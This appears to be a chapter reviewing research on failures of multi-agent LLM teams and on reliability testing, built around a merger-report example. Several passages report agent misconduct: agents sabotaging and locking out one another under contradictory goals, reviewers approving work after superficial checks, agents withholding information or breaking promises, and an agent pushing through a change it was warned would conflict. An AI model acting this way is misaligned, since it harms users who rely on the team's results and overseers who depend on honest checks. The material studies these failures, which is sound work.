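Researchers disagree about the cause of the loss in conversations. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute it to a mismatch between what users mean and how models interpret it, not a lack of ability. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, replaced all of a model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged." to test their influence. Scores rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1, so these replies explain little of the average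 loss. But among 237 conversations that had gone badly, replacing a single reply improved the result in 64%, though some of that improvement came from giving the model another try.

According to The Decoder, the researchers recommend asking the model to summarize all the requests and then starting a new chat with the summary. This is a handoff from one context to another, so handoffs can help or harm relevance, depending on whether the new context receives the whole request. For the merger report, the orchestrator could collect all the user's conditions, ask the user to confirm the list, and give every agent the same wording.

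### Comparing teams with single agents

Few studies that compare teams with single agents score relevance separately. Most score correctness or combine several qualities in one mark. The closest recent example is *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (Jansson, Strandberg and colleagues, 2026), a study conducted with a maker of network equipment. A single agent and an orchestrated team, both running on GPT-5.4 with the same data and tools, wrote reports on why two product tests had failed. Six employees rated the reports on qualities including correctness, clarity and usefulness.

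Usefulness is the closest of the ratings to relevance, though not quite the same. The single agent's median usefulness rating was 1.5 points higher on the first failure, and the team's was 2 points higher on the second. With so few reports and raters, these results don't favor either design. The team took about 130 seconds per report, compared with 40 for the single agent, and cost about twice as much. One of the team's reports mentioned an internal limit on retrieving logs, which was unrelated to the failure and confused readers.

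Studies of retrieval more often measure whether a system finds relevant documents. In *Developing an AI Assistant for Knowledge Management and Workforce Training* (2026), a team of agents found the relevant material within its top three results for 94% of questions about transportation, while a system that searched only once found it within its top five for 58%. The team could reword its query and search again, so a single agent that could do the same might have done as well. *MARO* (2026) cites less favorable results, including a 2025 study in which teams did worse than single agents on questions about agriculture.

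*DRBench Pro* (2026) measures how much of the necessary material a research report covers, which is closer to completeness than to relevance. On 24 cases, an open-source research system with repeated supervision scored almost 12 points higher than the benchmark's simpler setup, but it also had a larger budget for exploration. The paper leaves comparisons with equal budgets to future work.

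## Failures that persist in multi-agent systems

The third premise of the case for teams is that agents usually correct each other's mistakes before the team passes them on, so the mistakes do little harm. But an error can survive to the end of a run, as when the filings agent misstates the company's debt and the wrong figure reaches the final merger report. Such errors are a sign of weak checking. A type of error can also recur after developers switch to better models and prompts, in which case waiting for the next model won't solve the problem.

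### Fourteen ways to fail

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) compiled a catalog of team failures that many later studies use. They examined seven open-source systems. MetaGPT and ChatDev imitate software companies, with agents in roles such as programmer and reviewer. HyperAgent has a planner that directs other agents to search, edit and run code. AG2 is a toolkit for building teams, which the researchers used mainly for mathematics problems. Their AppWorld team has a supervisor and a specialist for each of several simulated apps. Magentic-One and OpenManus handle general tasks. Failure rates ranged from 41% to 86.7%, though on different benchmarks.

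Six experts began by reading 150 traces from five of the systems, without a list of failures to look for. The traces averaged over 15,000 lines, and each expert spent more than 20 hours on them. The experts labeled whatever went wrong and kept comparing cases until new traces revealed no new kinds of failure. Three of them then labeled the same five traces separately, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. They did this three times, with different traces each time.

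By the end, their agreement had reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ the rate expected by chance. The correction matters here because any one failure is absent from most runs, so even careless annotators would often agree. OpenAI's o1 model labeled the larger collection of 1,642 traces. In a test against the experts it agreed on 94% of labels, with a kappa of 0.77, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 74% agreement. It found 77% of the failures that the experts had marked, and about one in six of the failures it reported was a false alarm.

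The table shows the shares in the latest version of the study. They add up to 100%, so they are shares of all recorded failures. One run can contain several failures.

| Category | Failure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| System design (44%) | Repeating completed steps | 15.7% |
| | Not recognizing when to stop | 12.4% |
| | Violating the task's requirements | 11.8% |
| | Losing the conversation history | 2.8% |
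| | Departing from an assigned role | 1.5% |
| Misalignment between agents (32%) | Acting inconsistently with stated reasoning | 13.2% |
| | Drifting from the task | 7.4% |
| | Not asking for clarification | 6.8% |
| | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Withholding information | 0.85% |
| Verification (24%) | Checking incorrectly | 9.1% |
| | Checking incompletely or not at all | 8.2% |
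| | Ending too early | 6.2% |

An earlier version had different shares, which *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) quotes as 42% for design, 37% for misalignment and 21% for verification.

In a failure of system design, AG2 received a problem about ribbon that lacked the necessary numbers. One agent correctly answered that the problem couldn't be solved without more information, but the other kept telling it to continue. In a case of misalignment between agents, AppWorld's phone specialist had information about the username format for logging in but didn't pass it on. The supervisor didn't ask for it, and the login failed repeatedly. In a failure of verification, ChatDev wrote a chess program that compiled and passed review but didn't follow the game's rules.

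Only three of the 14 types of failure necessarily involve a second agent: ignoring its input, withholding information from it and taking over its role. Together they make up about 4% of all failures recorded. A single agent can also repeat steps, drift from the task or check its work badly. Cemri and colleagues have no single-agent runs for comparison, so their data don't show how many of the failures come from teamwork.

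The list also depends on the kind of team. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studied agents with private contexts and found no counterpart for three of the modes, including repeated steps, the most common one. It also found other failures, such as agents not discovering what another agent can do.

### Checks that miss errors

The verification failures are the most relevant to the premise that teams catch errors. MetaGPT and ChatDev, which have dedicated checking agents, generally had fewer total failures than the other systems. But many checking agents looked only at superficial features, such as whether the code compiled or still contained "TODO" comments, even when their instructions called for a thorough check. The equivalent in the merger team would be a reviewer that confirms the report has a section on debt but doesn't compare the debt figure with the filings.

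A successful run doesn't show that its checks worked, because there may have been no serious error to catch. Cemri and colleagues compared successful and failed runs of ChatDev and MetaGPT (22 successes and 38 failures, inferred from their percentages). Agents checked work incorrectly in 4 of the successes (18%) and 10 of the failures (26%), so faulty checks were fairly common even when the result was right.

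Withholding information appeared in two failed runs, and not recognizing when to stop appeared in four. Neither appeared in the 22 successful runs, so the researchers also conclude that some failures are more often fatal. The numbers are too small to support this, because the absence of these failures from successful runs could easily be chance.

More recent teams have similar problems. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a pipeline of agents that settled on a confident probability even though the later agents had not checked whether the earlier agents' evidence had any substance.

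### Attempted repairs

Cemri and colleagues tried to repair two of the systems without changing the model. In ChatDev, they first rewrote the role instructions so that only senior agents could end a discussion and testers had to look for unusual cases. They then changed the structure so that work went back for revision until the chief technology officer agent confirmed it satisfied all the reviews. In AG2, they first added a verification section to the prompt, then tried a new team of a problem solver, a coder and a verifier.

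| Version | ChatDev, writing programs | AG2 with GPT-4, mathematics | AG2 with GPT-4o, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.0% | 84.75% | 84.25% |
| Improved prompts | 34.4% | 89.75% | 89.00% |
| New structure | 40.6% | 85.50% | 88.83% |

ChatDev's gain of 15.6 points came from a test of only 32 tasks, on which the number of working programs rose from 8 to 13. Chance could account for much of that gain, and the new structure also let the team repeat its work, which takes more computation. On HumanEval, a standard coding test, the gain was under two points.

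In AG2, a better prompt did at least as well as a new team structure. With GPT-4, the gain from the new structure was not statistically significant. Yet Cemri and colleagues counted fewer failures after structural changes than after prompt changes in both systems. A team can evidently have fewer recorded failures without giving more correct answers.

These repairs show that a team's design affects its results even when the model stays the same. The models used, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old, so this evidence doesn't establish how often current teams fail. Finding out which failures persist with better models requires newer experiments.

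### Eighty agents and one game

Anthropic's fantasy-game test, described earlier, gave several generations of models the same job. Teams of 80 agents running the older models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, opened 876 and 980 pull requests (proposals to merge a change into the shared code) but closed few of them. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts largely by keeping to separate files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents shared much code and still merged most of their pull requests.

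Anthropic gave each agent a code-sharing score. If an agent wrote a fraction *w*ᵢ of file *i*, its score is the average of 1 − *w*ᵢ, the part that others wrote, with each file weighted by *w*ᵢ:

sharing = Σ *w*ᵢ(1 − *w*ᵢ) / Σ *w*ᵢ.

An agent that wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another scores 0.18, and one that wrote half of each scores 0.5.

Human programmers often work in separate files to avoid conflicts, so agents that do the same aren't necessarily failing. The finished games are better evidence that errors persisted, because they ran at a speed unsuited to people, had baffling interfaces and were very hard to learn. These faults appeared even when agents were instructed to form a group of play testers. Agents using newer models largely avoided conflicting changes but still didn't detect that the product was poor.

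### Contradictory goals

In another of Anthropic's tests, three agents running the same model had goals that could not all be met. Each had to convert the same program from Python into a different language, and at first none had any information about the others. The test ran for four hours, with 120 runs per model. With every model, agents soon treated the others' changes as deliberate interference and began to sabotage them.

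With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce that all three agents accepted. In most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, one agent forced the others out or the agents never reached a settlement. However, agents running Mythos models often locked the others out before negotiating, so the newer models were not simply more peaceful.

The original fault was in the instructions, which the agents could not have satisfied even by cooperating. But they could have limited the damage by finding out why the program kept changing and asking a person to decide. Many of the successful runs ended with such a request.

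### Pairs of coding agents

Most work falls between a shared goal with no conflicts and goals that exclude each other. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests this middle ground with 652 pairs of programming tasks. Two agents each add a different feature to the same software. The features are compatible but usually affect the same parts of the code. The agents work on separate machines and can message each other at any time. The benchmark then merges their changes, and the pair succeeds only if both features pass their tests.

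Pairs running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half the rate of a single agent that wrote both features. In a smaller test on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline is unavoidable if each agent adds another feature that has to work. If the features succeed independently, the two-agent rate implies that each works about 83% of the time, so three should all work 57% of the time and four 47%. The actual rates were well below this, which suggests that larger groups also coordinated worse.

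The agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages, which reduced conflicts between their edits but did not significantly raise their success rate. Pairs that shared a plan in the first message had conflicts 29.4% of the time, compared with 51.5% for other pairs, though pairs that coordinate better may also be more likely to start with a plan. The agents were fairly good at agreeing on where each would edit but worse at agreeing on what the code should do. One pair successfully divided up the lines but never discussed which parameter values to use, and their features didn't work together.

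Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs to find the causes. In 42%, an agent had received its partner's plan but worked as if the partner's code would not exist. In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised, and in 26%, communication broke down, for example when a direct question got no answer. Even a clear message can achieve little. In an exchange in Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), one agent warned that an addition would cause a conflict, and its partner replied that it would make it anyway.

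The difficulty of the programming doesn't explain all of these failures. In the version of the study for an October 2026 conference, Khatua and colleagues report that the best models failed about half the time even when each agent could write its own feature alone. Pairs of human programmers solved nine in ten tasks under the same constraints, compared with three in ten for agents.

Newer results are better. In *Relic*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected scores for GPT-5.5 in three arrangements. They also audited the benchmark and excluded 183 pairs with faulty or ambiguous tests. In one case, the instructions called a parameter "compress" but the test called it "compression".

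| Arrangement with GPT-5.5 | All 652 pairs | 469 valid pairs |
|---|---|---|
| One agent writes both features | 55.5% | 66.3% |
| Two equal agents | 50.5% | 59.1% |
| Team with a lead agent | 61.8% | 74.4% |

Two equal agents still did worse than one, but the loss was far smaller than in the original study. Some of the improvement may have come from better models, and some from letting the agents exchange code directly through the version-control program Git, as well as send messages. The loss was still large for at least one recent model, Claude Opus 4.6. On a subset of 47 valid pairs, it solved 26 as a single agent and only 13 as two equal agents.

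Sharing code also introduced a new kind of failure. In May 2026, the CooperBench team reported that equal agents produced identical changes 32% of the time because they copied each other's work, which left out one of the two features. The lead agent resolved most conflicts by combining the changes itself, but 87% of its team's remaining failures were broken or partial combinations. The main difficulty was therefore integrating the features rather than writing them.

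CooperBench deliberately uses overlapping tasks, which people following current advice would usually give to one agent. Its scores are weak evidence about work that divides cleanly, such as searching news and filings separately. They are more relevant to the step where the merger team has to reconcile what those searches found.

### Poor design or missing skill

Cemri and colleagues attribute many failures to how developers organize teams. They compare this to human organizations, where capable people can fail because of bad structure, and they conjecture that better models alone won't be enough to prevent these failures. Khatua and colleagues instead emphasize a lack of social intelligence, by which they mean the ability to understand others, communicate and coordinate.

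Cemri and colleagues' own data allow a rough comparison of the two explanations. They ran two open models, CodeLlama 7B and the much stronger Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, in both ChatDev and MetaGPT, with 100 runs of each combination. Adding up the recorded failures gives these averages per run:

| Model | ChatDev | MetaGPT |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 2.9 | 2.1 |

Replacing CodeLlama with the stronger model reduced failures by 63% in both systems, while replacing ChatDev with MetaGPT reduced them by about 27% with both models. The model mattered more here, partly because CodeLlama was so weak, but some failures depended heavily on the system's design. With the stronger model, agents failed to recognize when to stop in 94 of ChatDev's 100 runs and only 3 of MetaGPT's. A better model can therefore remove many failures but leave others almost unchanged until the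 system is redesigned.

Du and colleagues provide more recent evidence that design matters. In their system, Relic, agents propose rules when problems recur, and software enforces the rules the team adopts. One team, for instance, required agents to check any change to a shared interface against its written specification and current tests. In a matched comparison, an ordinary team accepted 168 pieces of code but merged only two pull requests, much like the older models in Anthropic's game. The Relic team accepted 118 pieces of code and merged 76 pull requests.

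Enforcing rules seems to help agents more than only letting them read the rules. Du and colleagues tested this with teams of new agents. The software that the teams wrote passed 25.4% of behavioral tests when they had no rules, 34.6% when they could only read the rules, and 41.2% when a program also enforced them. The 95% interval for the benefit of enforcement runs from 0.7 to 15.6 percentage points, so the benefit could be very small.

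On the 47 CooperBench pairs, two Relic agents running Claude Opus 4.6 solved 28, compared with 13 for two ordinary agents and 26 for a single agent with the same model. The enforced rules made up for the loss from working together, but solving two more pairs is not convincing evidence that two agents are better than one. Du and colleagues report that Relic also beat the GPT-5.5 team with a lead agent, by 79.1% to 74.4%. That comparison uses different models, and the result depends on excluding some pairs. Before the exclusions, the GPT-5.5 team was ahead by half a point on the pairs that both had completed.

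The human results are the best evidence that the agents lack a skill, because people succeeded under the same constraints without a lead agent or enforced rules. But the agents may not lack it entirely. Khatua and colleagues found that successful agents sometimes divided roles, reserved particular lines of code or negotiated a choice between two plans without being told to. They conclude that the ability exists but is unreliable. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) supports this. In cooperative games such as the cooking game Overcooked, coding agents modeled their partners' behavior, signaled conventions and revised them when a partner departed from them. They often beat methods designed for cooperation with unfamiliar partners, though their results in the card game Hanabi were mixed.

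The two explanations are compatible, since good design can make up for unreliable skill. An agent that forgets its partner's plan does less damage if software blocks any change that breaks the partner's tests. Design is also easier to change than skill for a developer who can't retrain the model. *Maat* (2026) proposes using ordinary code to run fixed checks at every handoff, such as whether a message contains all the required fields. Such a check could catch a missing debt figure but not a wrong one, and *Maat* does not claim to solve every failure in the catalog.

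### Training agents to cooperate

Khatua and colleagues think the failures can be solved, but not with better prompts, which helped only marginally in their tests. According to Stanford HAI, they recommend training models with rewards for successful coordination. Cemri and colleagues also suggest targeted training, since developers don't generally train models to work out what information another agent needs.

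Such training may help. Zou's trained teams, described earlier, solved problems that none of their members solved alone. The useful behavior already appears in some CooperBench runs, so training would have something to reinforce. In April 2026 CooperBench released a fine-tuned "cooperator" model, but its listing includes no scores.

This evidence falls well short of showing that training agents together will remove the failures. One difficulty is deciding how much agents should trust each other. Khatua and colleagues suspect that models learn to demand evidence, which is sensible with users who may mislead them but awkward with a partner whose code they can't see. Making agents more trusting would expose them to false reports, as in the test with a lying scout, and could encourage false consensus. A safer approach is to make claims easy to check, for example by having an agent paste a function's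 exact definition instead of reporting that the work is done.

Training also needs a way to recognize success. CooperBench has tests for every feature, although the audit found many of them faulty. A merger report has no such tests, and an agent that learns to satisfy a superficial reviewer may get no better at spotting the wrong debt figure. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) notes that teams that learn their own structure can settle on different structures in different training runs, so one good run does not establish that a method works.

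Anthropic argues that coordination does not emerge naturally from greater intelligence or from making each agent well behaved. Its own tests nevertheless show large differences between models, and some of the newest coordinate much better. But training cannot reconcile incompatible instructions. If one user tells the merger team to keep the deal secret and another tells it to interview the target's customers, even the best-trained agents can only notice the conflict early and ask which instruction to follow.

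## Reliability tests before use

Suppose a developer tests two agents from the merger team separately. The filings agent extracts the right figures for 90% of companies. The agent that writes the recommendation is right 95% of the time when it receives correct figures. The developer still can't calculate how often the team will be right, because the writer's tests never included the filings agent's mistakes. If *q* is the chance that the figures are right, and the writer succeeds at rate *s*₁ with right figures and *s*₀ with wrong ones, the team's accuracy is

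*qs*₁ + (1 − *q*)*s*₀.

If the writer always passes errors on, *s*₀ is zero and the team is right 85.5% of the time. If it corrects 80% of them, the team is right 93.5% of the time. Testing the agents separately measures *q* and *s*₁ but not *s*₀. *s*₁ may also change in the team, because the filings agent's correct reports may be longer or less tidy than the ones the developer wrote for the test.

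People can therefore test a modular system piece by piece, as stated in the fifth premise, but they also have to test how the pieces work together. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents for critical infrastructure, recommends evaluating both the agents and the communication, coordination and delegation between them, since small errors can spread through a network of agents.

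### Success on every try

Teams with the same average accuracy can also fail in very different patterns. A team with 90% accuracy might fail every time on the same 10% of companies, perhaps because they are banks and lay out their accounts differently. Or it might fail at random in 10% of runs, whatever the company. A user could avoid the first kind of failure by not using the team for banks. Testers can't distinguish the two patterns if they run the team only once on each company.

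Repeated runs can show whether a team's failures are spread across all tasks or concentrated on a few. The measure pass^*k* is the chance that all *k* tries at the same task succeed. If a team has a 90% chance of success on every task, it passes eight independent tries 0.9⁸ = 43% of the time. If it always fails on tasks about banks, which make up 10% of the total, and always succeeds on the rest, it passes all eight tries on 90% of tasks. With a 90% average and independent tries, the average pass^8 can't be lower than 43%, and it rises as failures concentrate on fewer tasks.

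Many benchmarks report pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds, which makes a model look more reliable than pass^*k*, the chance that all *k* succeed. Suppose a model gets a question right in five of six tries. Any group of four tries includes a success, so pass@4 is 100%. But only 5 of the 15 possible groups contain no failure, so pass^4 is 33%.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) used both measures to test 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with one original and three variants that change details such as names, order or layout. To meet the strictest standard, a model must answer each of the four questions in a family correctly four times, for 16 right answers in all.

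| Model | One try | Four tries at one question | All 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |

The top five models scored 96% to 98% on one try but averaged 85.8% on the strictest score. If GPT-6.2 Astra's failures had been independent, it would have passed only about 70% of families. It did better because it got a few questions wrong almost every time and the rest right. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and the other half from answers that varied between tries.

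A model that failed one question in a family was only slightly more likely to fail the others. Among the top 12 models, most families with any failure had just one troublesome question. Passing a test with one wording is therefore weak evidence that a model will pass with another. This matters for teams because an orchestrator may word the same subtask differently in each run.

The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed, so these scores don't estimate how often models fail in ordinary use. The questions also involved no tools or teams, and 73% of wrong answers came from misperceiving images, which would matter less for a merger report based on text. The results also don't show that people are more consistent than models. People answered the original questions correctly 90.8% of the time, but the researchers did not test them repeatedly or on the variants.

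### Twelve measures of an agent

Consistency is only one part of reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve measures in four groups, drawing on practice in aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures are dangerous.

| Dimension | What the measures compare |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes, types of action, order of actions, and use of time and money across repeated runs |
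| Robustness | Accuracy with and without tool failures, changed data formats or reworded requests |
| Predictability | The agent's stated confidence and its actual success, in three ways |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks set rules, and how severe the violations are |

The outcome consistency score for each task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the agent's success rate on that task. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds, 0 if it succeeds half the time and 0.64 if it succeeds 90% of the time. An agent that always fails also scores 1, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy. Each robustness score is accuracy under a disturbance divided by accuracy without it, like the 89% retained accuracy figure given earlier.

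Two of the predictability measures are easy to confuse. Calibration, as in the debate experiments, is how closely confidence matches the success rate, while discrimination is how well confidence separates successes from failures. A merger team that reports 80% confidence in every recommendation and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the user choose which recommendations to check. The third measure, the Brier score, combines calibration and discrimination.

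The safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and the average severity of violations, where the worst violations have a severity of 1. A team that leaked a secret merger in 1% of runs would score 0.99, which looks excellent. Rabanser and colleagues therefore leave safety out of their overall score and treat it as a separate requirement.

The researchers applied the measures to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents worked on GAIA's 165 validation tasks and on 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, in which an agent handles airline bookings and refunds. Each agent did every task five times and also received five rewordings of each request. In separate runs, the researchers gave tools a 20% chance of failing and changed the format of data.

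Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, which improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on some runs. They chose similar types of action in each run but varied the order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a task.

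Results on other measures were better. Calibration improved noticeably, and recent models broke fewer rules, though wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse. Most agents handled tool failures and format changes well, but many were still sensitive to harmless rewording of the request.

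The overall score depends on debatable choices. It gives weight to whether agents take the same path each time, which helps an auditor but may not matter to someone who wants a good merger report. Rabanser and colleagues accept that users may drop this measure for open-ended work. They used only two benchmarks, with one agent design for each. They also set the models to minimize random variation where possible, so agents may be less consistent in ordinary use.

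All the systems were single agents, so the good results with failed tools may not carry over to teams. A tool that stops responding is easier to notice than a plausible false report from another agent, and this second kind of fault did far more damage in the MAS-FIRE experiments.

### How many runs are enough

A few clean runs are weak evidence of a low failure rate. If a system fails with probability *p* in each independent run, the chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of *p* or more with 95% confidence, a tester needs enough runs to bring that chance down to 5%:

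*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*.

To claim with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, a tester needs 2,995 runs without a failure. If one run fails, the tester needs more runs to support the same claim.

| Failure rate to rule out | Runs with no failures | Runs with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 46 |
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 93 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 |

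The tester has to decide in advance how many runs to do and how many failures to allow, because stopping at a convenient moment makes the system look better than it is. Even a good system may not pass. One that fails once in 10,000 runs has only a 74% chance of completing 2,995 runs without a failure.

The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, that the system doesn't change, and that the tester notices every failure. A team's success in 3,000 tests on manufacturers is little evidence of how it will perform on banks, and a new model or prompt makes it a different system. If reviewers catch only half of the bad reports, 3,000 apparently clean runs support a failure rate below 1 in 500, not 1 in 1,000.

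Repeating a few tasks many times is a poor substitute for testing many tasks. Suppose the 3,000 runs cover 30 companies, with 100 runs each, and the correlation between outcomes for the same company is 0.5. Each company's 100 runs then count as about two independent runs, by the formula for effective votes given earlier. The whole test is equivalent to about 60 independent runs, enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 20.

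Some targets are far too strict to confirm by testing. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which would take about three billion failure-free hours to confirm in this way. Engineers therefore also need reasons, based on a system's design, to expect it to be safe. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) argues, without measurements, that reliability comes mainly from architecture, such as separate components, checks on every message between them and tight limits on what each tool may do.

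A modular design can reduce the amount of testing if testers plant errors. Suppose the filings agent gets the debt figure right for 149 companies in a row, which rules out an error rate of 1 in 50, and the reviewer catches all of 59 planted errors, which rules out a miss rate of 1 in 20. Together, these results suggest wrong debt figures reach the final report in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs (1/50 × 1/20). This takes 208 tests instead of 2,995, although the confidence that both limits hold is only about 90%. The result covers only this kind of failure, and it depends on planted errors being as hard to spot as real ones.

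### Tracing a failure to its source

When a test run fails, the developer needs to know which agent to repair. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines the "decisive error" as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If the filings agent misstates the debt at step 12 and the writer repeats the figure at step 30, the decisive error is at step 12.

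The Who&When dataset contains 184 failures from 127 teams of AI agents. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total labeling the agent and step responsible for each failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels before discussing them. GPT-4o then tried to find the same errors. It named the right agent 53.5% of the time when it read the whole record of a failure at once. It found the exact step most often when it read the record one step at a time, but even then it was right only 14.2% of the time. On the longest records, its accuracy in finding the step fell almost to zero.

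Newer methods do much better. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first has a model map which steps use information from earlier ones. The model then marks suspicious steps, traces where their information came from and how later steps used it, and chooses the decisive error. With GLM-5.2, DeFA identified the agent responsible in 72.3% of the Who&When failures and the exact step in 52.7%. The same model reading the whole record at once scored 62.5% and 17.9%, so most of the improvement in finding the step came from the method.

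In one case, a team had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. A web agent retrieved the correct table at step 12, but at step 16 another agent overlooked the film *Demon Slayer*, and the team answered five instead of six. DeFA correctly identified step 16 as the error, because the table already contained the necessary information.

Tracing failures through long records is still difficult. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) report finding the exact step at fault in 50.0% of failures from automatically generated teams, whose records have at most ten steps, and in 32.8% of failures from a hand-designed team with records of up to 130 steps.

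Specially trained models can speed up the analysis. *StepFinder* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cut the time to analyze a record by 79% compared with the fastest method that relied on a language model's reasoning, and also improved accuracy. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model's internal activity and reports finding the exact step more often than the strongest rival tested, by 5.7 points on the generated teams and 9.2 on the hand-designed one.

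Fuller records also make it easier to find the step at fault. The Who&When records show what agents produced but not everything they received. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 220 failures with complete inputs, instructions and tool results. An agent that searched these records found the exact step 30% of the time, compared with 17% when it could not see the inputs and the description of the system. Letting it rerun the system from suspicious steps raised accuracy slightly, to 33%. The merger team's developer should therefore save each agent's instructions and incoming messages as well as its reports.

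Blame can be ambiguous. If a reviewer is supposed to check the debt figure and misses the error, Chen and colleagues blame the reviewer, but the filings agent is to blame under the earliest-mistake rule, and both may need fixing. People also find long records harder to judge. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), chance-corrected agreement between annotators on the critical step was 0.91 for customer-service runs averaging 29 steps and 0.67 for coding runs averaging 120.

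High scores on planted errors can be misleading. DeFA found the exact step 80.3% of the time in a dataset of such errors, far above its result on Who&When. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) shows that planting an error can leave clues unrelated to the mistake itself. In one system, the agent's recorded reasoning nearly always stopped at the planted error. Models trained on these examples found the error at least 99.7% of the time, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers added ordinary reasoning after it. The accuracy of models without this training fell by at most 9 points.

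In another dataset, a simple classifier that read one step at a time found 65.7% of planted errors but only 20.0% of natural ones, though the two groups also contained different kinds of task. The reviewer that caught all 59 planted debt errors might also do worse on real ones. A tester can reduce this risk by testing the reviewer on mistakes the filings agent has actually made.

Even imperfect tracing can guide repairs. Zhang and colleagues found that methods often wrong about individual failures still identified the agent responsible for the most failures overall. Deng and colleagues used DeFA's diagnoses to revise an agent's written instructions, which raised accuracy on later tasks by 6 to 15 points more than the existing revision method. A developer can use such tools to decide which agent to examine first, but a person should confirm the cause of any serious failure.

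### A test program for the merger report

The measures and experiments suggest a program of eight steps. Some have direct evidence behind them, while others are reasonable proposals.

| Step | Example for the merger team | Support |
|---|---|---|
| State the intended use and tolerable failure rate | Listed manufacturers; serious errors in fewer than 1 report in 20 | Proposal from safety engineering |
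| Compare with a single agent | Same model, tools and token limit | Strong evidence that unmatched comparisons mislead |
| Repeat runs | 60 companies, five runs each | Strong evidence that single runs hide inconsistency |
| Disturb the inputs | Misspelled names, reworded requests, missing pages | Strong evidence that these can lower accuracy |
| Inject faults at each agent and handoff | False debt figure, lost clause, partial report | Good evidence that this exposes weaknesses |
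| Check relevance | Each of the user's conditions, at every handoff and in the final report | Good evidence that handoffs lose conditions; the checklist is a proposal |
| Retest after changes | New model, prompt, tool or data source | Good evidence that small changes matter; the amount of retesting is a judgment |
| Release in stages and monitor | People check every early report | Proposal |

Testers need to define what counts as a serious error before testing starts. For this team, it could be a wrong debt figure, a missed clause about the largest customer or a failure to address one of the user's conditions. The success or failure of a past merger is a poor test of a report, because sound advice can turn out badly. Experts can rate the recommendation separately.

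A model tested on past deals may have learned the outcome in training or may find it in a news search. The tester could use recent deals, restrict searches to documents from before the announcement, and include some filings with a planted clause. A second person should check the answer key. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24.

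The comparison with a single agent should come early. If the single agent does as well on the same budget, the developer can choose the simpler system and skip most of the handoff tests. If the team does better, results from the 60 companies give a first estimate of its failure rate. Sixty companies with no serious error in the first run would barely be enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 20. The other four runs for each company show whether the recommendation varies under identical conditions.

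Testing every fault that thoroughly would take many runs. Suppose the fourth agent sends instructions to three investigators and receives three reports, making six handoffs. With three kinds of fault (a missing, partial or false message) and 59 runs for each combination, testing would take 1,062 runs, not counting faults inside the agents. It makes sense to start with false and partial messages, which are harder to notice than missing ones, and with the agent that combines the reports. Fault injection is good at finding weaknesses, but the experiments behind it were done in the laboratory, so they don't show how well passing the tests predicts reliability in use.

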